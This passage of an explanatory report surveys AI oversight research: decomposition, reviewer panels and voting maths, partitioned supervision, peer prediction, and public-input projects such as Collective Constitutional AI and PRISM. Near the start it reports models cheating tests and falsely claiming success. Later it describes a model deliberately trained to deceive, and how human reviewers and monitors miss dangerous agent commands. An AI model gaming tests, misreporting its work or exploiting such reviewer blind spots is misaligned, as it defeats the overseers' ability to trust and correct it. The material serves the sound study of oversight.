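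Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make such overlaps more common, because agents may share the same weights, training data and training methods. Agents may also make mistakes that look nothing like human ones. If they were trained partly on human approval, their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. Reviewers will also have more work to check. Current models already misreport their results. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

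Human researchers share mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. Science usually recovers from such errors because people keep testing and revising their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not be able to recover in time, because a wrong conclusion could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

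One reply is that splitting doesn't have to be perfect. Bowkis and colleagues agree that it is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and for training, any improvement over unaided judgement may be worth having. But the judgement about whether to release a powerful system has to be right, so an improvement may not be enough.

They also propose some remedies. Researchers could map how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, as safety engineers do in other fields. They could ask an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and see whether reviewers with AI help find them. An agent could also replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people have time to read carefully. The score for these studies would depend on how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. Reading only the new studies would save reviewers a lot of work,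 but if all the original studies shared a false assumption, the new ones could score well by repeating it.

### Should anyone build systems that need this kind of oversight?

The online post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* makes the more basic objection that nobody should be trying to build an "AI CEO", a system that runs a company in ways people can't evaluate. It says researchers should instead make AI reliable at simpler work that people can judge, and try to build broad agreement against going further. On this view, better oversight of superhuman work is mostly a way to make AI more capable, since it lets companies train AI for jobs they couldn't otherwise teach it.

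A commenter on the post replies that any system clever enough to run a company is dangerous, whether or not anyone gives it the job. The commenter adds that companies keep building larger models anyway, and that if they could train those models only on results they can measure, the models would become very good at predicting and manipulating the measurements. The commenter would rather ask companies to stop building such powerful models than discourage research on overseeing them. The post's author answers that the two requests are compatible, because both require people to take the risks seriously and coordinate.

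Another commenter accepts that superhuman supervision will be useful but questions why safety researchers should work on it. The commenter argues that companies will have a strong commercial reason to develop it themselves, so safety researchers could concentrate on work that companies would neglect. This argument is more persuasive for training methods that improve a product than for checks that might delay its release.

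The post also describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem. If people trust a system because a trusted assistant helped them check it, they also need a reason to trust the assistant. Leike and colleagues compare their argument to a proof by induction, in which the first case is true and each case guarantees the next. Their first case is a model that does narrow tasks people can judge without help. But according to the post, nobody has yet shown how to build even that assistant safely. Anthropic's approval trial gives this doubt some support, since its testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

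The post does describe a use for AI-assisted judgement in work that people can already evaluate. A company could have one group judge a system with AI help and another judge it without, and release the system only if both groups concluded that it was safe. A misleading assistant could then cause a false alarm but could not by itself get a system approved. However, the company could release only systems that people can judge without help.

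## Can oversight be shared among many people?

Debate and amplification give an overseer help from AI, while distributed feedback adds more people. A company might want more reviewers because one reviewer can't check everything, or because one reviewer's opinions shouldn't decide how a product behaves for millions of users. In the first case, the extra people are there to catch mistakes, and the company can count how many more they catch. In the second, they are there to bring different values.

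People can disagree about facts or about preferences. If five engineers disagree about whether a command deletes customer records, at least one of them is wrong, but if they disagree about how often an agent should interrupt them, each may be right about their own preference. Many decisions involve both kinds of disagreement. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of them may have misread a command, and others may tolerate more risk.

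### What five reviewers add

Suppose each of five reviewers is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

Majority voting helps only when each reviewer is right more than half the time. The testers in Anthropic's approval trial refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a majority of five such people, deciding independently, would refuse about 2%. It would be better to let any one of them block a command, since the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.864⁵, or about 52%.

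This takes five times the labour and causes more false alarms. If each reviewer also refuses 3% of harmless commands, the group blocks 14% of them.

The extra reviews might also do more good if spent on other transcripts. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Suppose the company could do 250 reviews, each with a 13.6% chance of catching a harmful transcript. If every transcript were harmful, reviewing 50 transcripts five times each would catch 26, while reviewing 250 once each would catch 34. Reviewing a transcript a second time is more useful than reviewing a new one only if the already reviewed transcript was at least 16% more likely beforehand to be harmful. A good ranking of the flagged transcripts could easily identify differences that large.

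All these figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but people tend to miss the same things. Suppose 20% of dangerous commands look suspicious, each reviewer catches 68% of those, and nobody catches the rest. Each reviewer still catches 13.6% of all dangerous commands, but five together catch only 20%. Majority voting can even lower accuracy. If reviewers are right 90% of the time on easy cases and 30% of the time on equally common hard ones, each is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 58% of the time.

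| Rule | One reviewer | Five with independent mistakes | Five with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides | 60% right | 68% right | 58% right |
| Any one may block | 13.6% caught | 52% caught | 20% caught |

An online game in which people approve or refuse an agent's commands gives some evidence of shared blind spots. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players missed 52.5% of the attacks that hid behind a familiar script name, compared with 28.4% of other attacks meant to steal data. They missed the hardest command 64.7% of the time. If five people each had an independent one-in-three chance of missing a threat, all five would miss it 0.4% of the time. At the miss rate for the hardest command, that figure rises to 11%.

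### Specialists who can only rule things out

Reviewers with different knowledge should have fewer blind spots in common. Yin and colleagues propose partitioned supervision, in which each specialist judges only their own field. Suppose a medical question has four possible answers, each from a different specialty. The researchers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the correct answer. If the specialist says no, they have ruled out one option.

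To estimate an AI system's accuracy from the "no" verdicts, the researchers count how often the system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. With K options, the formula is:

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × share of ruled-out options avoided − (K − 2)

The formula corrects for luck, because with four options a wrong answer still avoids the ruled-out option two times in three. For example, if specialists rule out one option on each of 300 questions and the system avoids that option on 276 of them (92%), its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 76%.

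An accuracy of 76% means that about 72 answers were wrong, but the specialists directly exposed only 24 of them. The method can therefore measure how reliable a system is when nobody knows all the answers, but one specialist's verdict is a weak safeguard against any particular mistake.

Partial verdicts also give a less precise estimate. Matching the precision of one full answer takes this many of them:

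1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy

That is about 3.6 in the example above. With 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, it is 71.

The estimate is correct on average only if the specialist is chosen at random, exactly one option is right, and the specialists don't make mistakes. If they ruled out the correct answer 5% of the time, the estimate in the example would fall from 76% to about 73%. Yin and colleagues point to existing variants of the method for biased or uncertain verdicts, but did not test them.

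In the experiments, the formula behaved as the theory predicts. On summaries of medical papers, full answers gave an estimated accuracy of 70.4%, partial verdicts 68.8%, and a weighted combination 69.7%, with the smallest margin of error. Sorting Japanese company reports into 16 industries was much harder. With only 496 reports, partial verdicts gave an estimate of 10.8%, give or take 16 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful.

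Yin and colleagues generated the verdicts from known answers rather than asking real specialists, so the experiments test the mathematics but can't show how often a cardiologist would wrongly rule out a heart condition.

They also used the estimates as a training signal. A program searched through ways of arranging calls to a language model and kept those with the highest estimated accuracy. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. This shows that partial verdicts can guide a search, but not how much better the search would have done with full answers. The researchers also reported the better of two ways of computing the score.

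Yin and colleagues suggest that the method could also help with debugging. If the new payment code fails, the engineers responsible for login, billing and refunds could each say whether the fault is in their part. But if each part works alone and the fault appears only when they are combined, all three could truthfully say no. The method assumes that one of the options is right, so somebody would have to add "the connections between the parts" as an option and find an engineer who can judge it.

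### Scoring reviewers against each other

Peer prediction needs no answer key and no list of options. It scores a report by how much it helps someone predict what other people will report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from research on getting honest answers out of crowds. The score for the first of two reviewers is:

log(chance of the second report, given the first) − log(chance of the second report)

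Suppose a predictor gives a 20% chance that the second reviewer will report a certain rounding error. If reading the first reviewer's report raises this to 60% and the second reviewer does report the error, the first reviewer scores log 3, or about 1.1. If the first report is misleading and lowers the chance to 10%, but the second reviewer still reports the error, the score is about −0.7.

A reviewer who understands the code can often guess what others will find, including the mistakes they will make. An invented answer usually helps the predictor less. Qiu and colleagues show that if everyone starts with the same expectations, nobody can gain by lying while the others are honest. If their expectations differ, this still holds approximately when the group is large and varied enough. But an honest report can be wrong, and if all the reviewers share a false belief, a report that repeats it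 will predict the others' reports well.

Language models played every role in the experiments. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using a model about 60 times smaller as the predictor. The second round of training recovered most of the accuracy lost in the first, and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

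Small predictors often did better than large ones. A model that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor relies more on the report because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading report makes its predictions worse than it would a strong predictor's.

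The results were uneven, though. One small predictor gave the honest answer the higher score on 80% of questions, but another pairing did so on only 44%, which is worse than guessing. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, correct answers tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones. The link between scores and accuracy was strong in mathematics, almost absent in the humanities, and reversed in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by testing it on questions with known answers, but as with debate, good results on those may not carry over to harder questions.

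In one test with four participants, the method punished deception when only one was deceptive but rewarded it when two or more were. The method worked better with a smaller predictor, but the proofs don't cover participants who work together. These limits matter if a company uses several copies of one model as reviewers, because whatever makes one copy deceptive is likely to affect them all.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

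Even with more checking capacity, someone still has to decide what the checkers should want. Several projects have asked large groups of people about this, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used their responses to train a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the project. It used constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles.

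The participants, 1,002 US adults, proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on each other's, casting 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed with it.

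This rule favours statements that both groups like. If 90% of one group and 81% of the other agree, the score is 0.73, just above the cut-off of 0.723. A statement backed by 95% of a group containing two thirds of the voters, but only 30% of the rest, has 73% support overall. Its score is 0.29, so it fails. Because a large majority can lose, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". But the rule does not protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. The cut-off is also arbitrary, because Huang and colleagues chose it so that the public list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own.

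About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in which list they used. The models were about equally good at mathematics and language tasks, and the one that used the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

However, the public's model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People who want an impartial chatbot don't want it to repeat their views, so a model can follow the public's wishes while resembling the public less.

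The researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) likewise noted that research on constitutional AI had not yet investigated how far a model follows any particular principle. The public's list also has no rule for conflicts between principles, so the model has to decide how to handle them.

### How much people disagree

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The researchers let participants choose their own topics and encouraged them to raise controversial subjects and matters important to them.

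The ranking of models depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and another fell seven among those from Asia. In the US sample, the most popular model got the top rating in only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, where it competed with at most three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone.

They also simulated having small panels of participants choose a model. Larger panels usually made better choices for the population. But a panel of 100 white Americans seemed to make better choices for the US population as a whole than a representative panel of 100, while leaving non-white people worse off. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel.

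People can express a preference only if one of the answers offered reflects it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, their choices can't reveal this difference.

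The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as tradition or individual freedom. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the answers 21 leading models gave in English matched only 41% of those preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four answers from the same model reflected traditional values, or none put economic and physical security first.

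When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on the more varied answers also learned to express a chosen set of values much more reliably, although an AI judge both supplied the preferences and graded the results. The researchers used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study disagreement about the same answers.

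### What a company does with the answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

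The 80% may be too high because the AI model had already learned from data on human preferences. Its ranking could partly reflect what people like rather than what the document requires.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It argued that participants had judged each answer in isolation, without considering, for instance, how a permissive rule might allow large-scale political manipulation. That is a reasonable concern, but it means the public had only an advisory role in the company's decision. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

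*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), a follow-up, looked at people's reasons, using criteria that participants had rated or written for what a good answer to each prompt should do. Some criteria conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary and another wanted an explanation of the Islamic context.

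Hitzig and colleagues published the full set of criteria and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They then asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Given two answers, both versions predicted which one placed higher in the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, but predicted which one an individual preferred only a little over 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The short version is easier to use, but the researchers acknowledge that it favours the dominant views among the participants. In the Senegal example, it left out both instructions about religion.

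The criteria also show where models fall short. OpenAI's GPT-5 models typically met at least two of the four criteria in the short version. Hitzig and colleagues only compared existing models, so their results don't show whether training on the criteria would produce a model that people prefer.

When people disagree, a company can offer several defaults or let users choose, instead of averaging their views. This works well for a chatbot's tone or its treatment of religion, but less well for agents whose actions affect other people. If two engineers share a database and disagree about whether an agent may delete old records, separate settings won't help, because records deleted under one engineer's settings are gone for both.

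### Who is left out

Each project excluded people in ways that could change its results. Huang and colleagues screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had data problems. They also couldn't balance their sample by race. PRISM included only English speakers, and its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. OpenAI's participants had to read English. Community Alignment covers five languages but only five countries.

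The organisers also chose most of the questions. Only PRISM let people write all their own prompts, and OpenAI wrote both the prompts and the possible answers. None of the projects specifically asked for the views of people affected by an AI system they don't use, such as job applicants whose résumés an agent screens.

### Can a crowd oversee work its members can't judge?

The public-input projects did not test this. They mostly asked people what they wanted from a chatbot, which takes no special expertise to answer. But people's preferences can depend on facts they don't know. Someone might prefer a reassuring answer about chest pain until a doctor explains that it leaves out a warning sign, and a thousand people without medical training could all make the same mistake.

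The public could set the goals, and specialists could judge whether a system meets them. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes a similar combination of public will and expert intelligence. For example, the public might decide how cautious a medical assistant should be, and doctors could check whether its warnings are correct.

Partitioned supervision and peer prediction are meant for work that no participant can judge alone, but the experiments used simulated specialists and language models. A sandwiching test could use real specialists instead. Each would see only the questions in their own field, and a panel with all the relevant expertise would grade the result. It would show how often specialists wrongly rule out the right answer and how often several of them miss the same fault.
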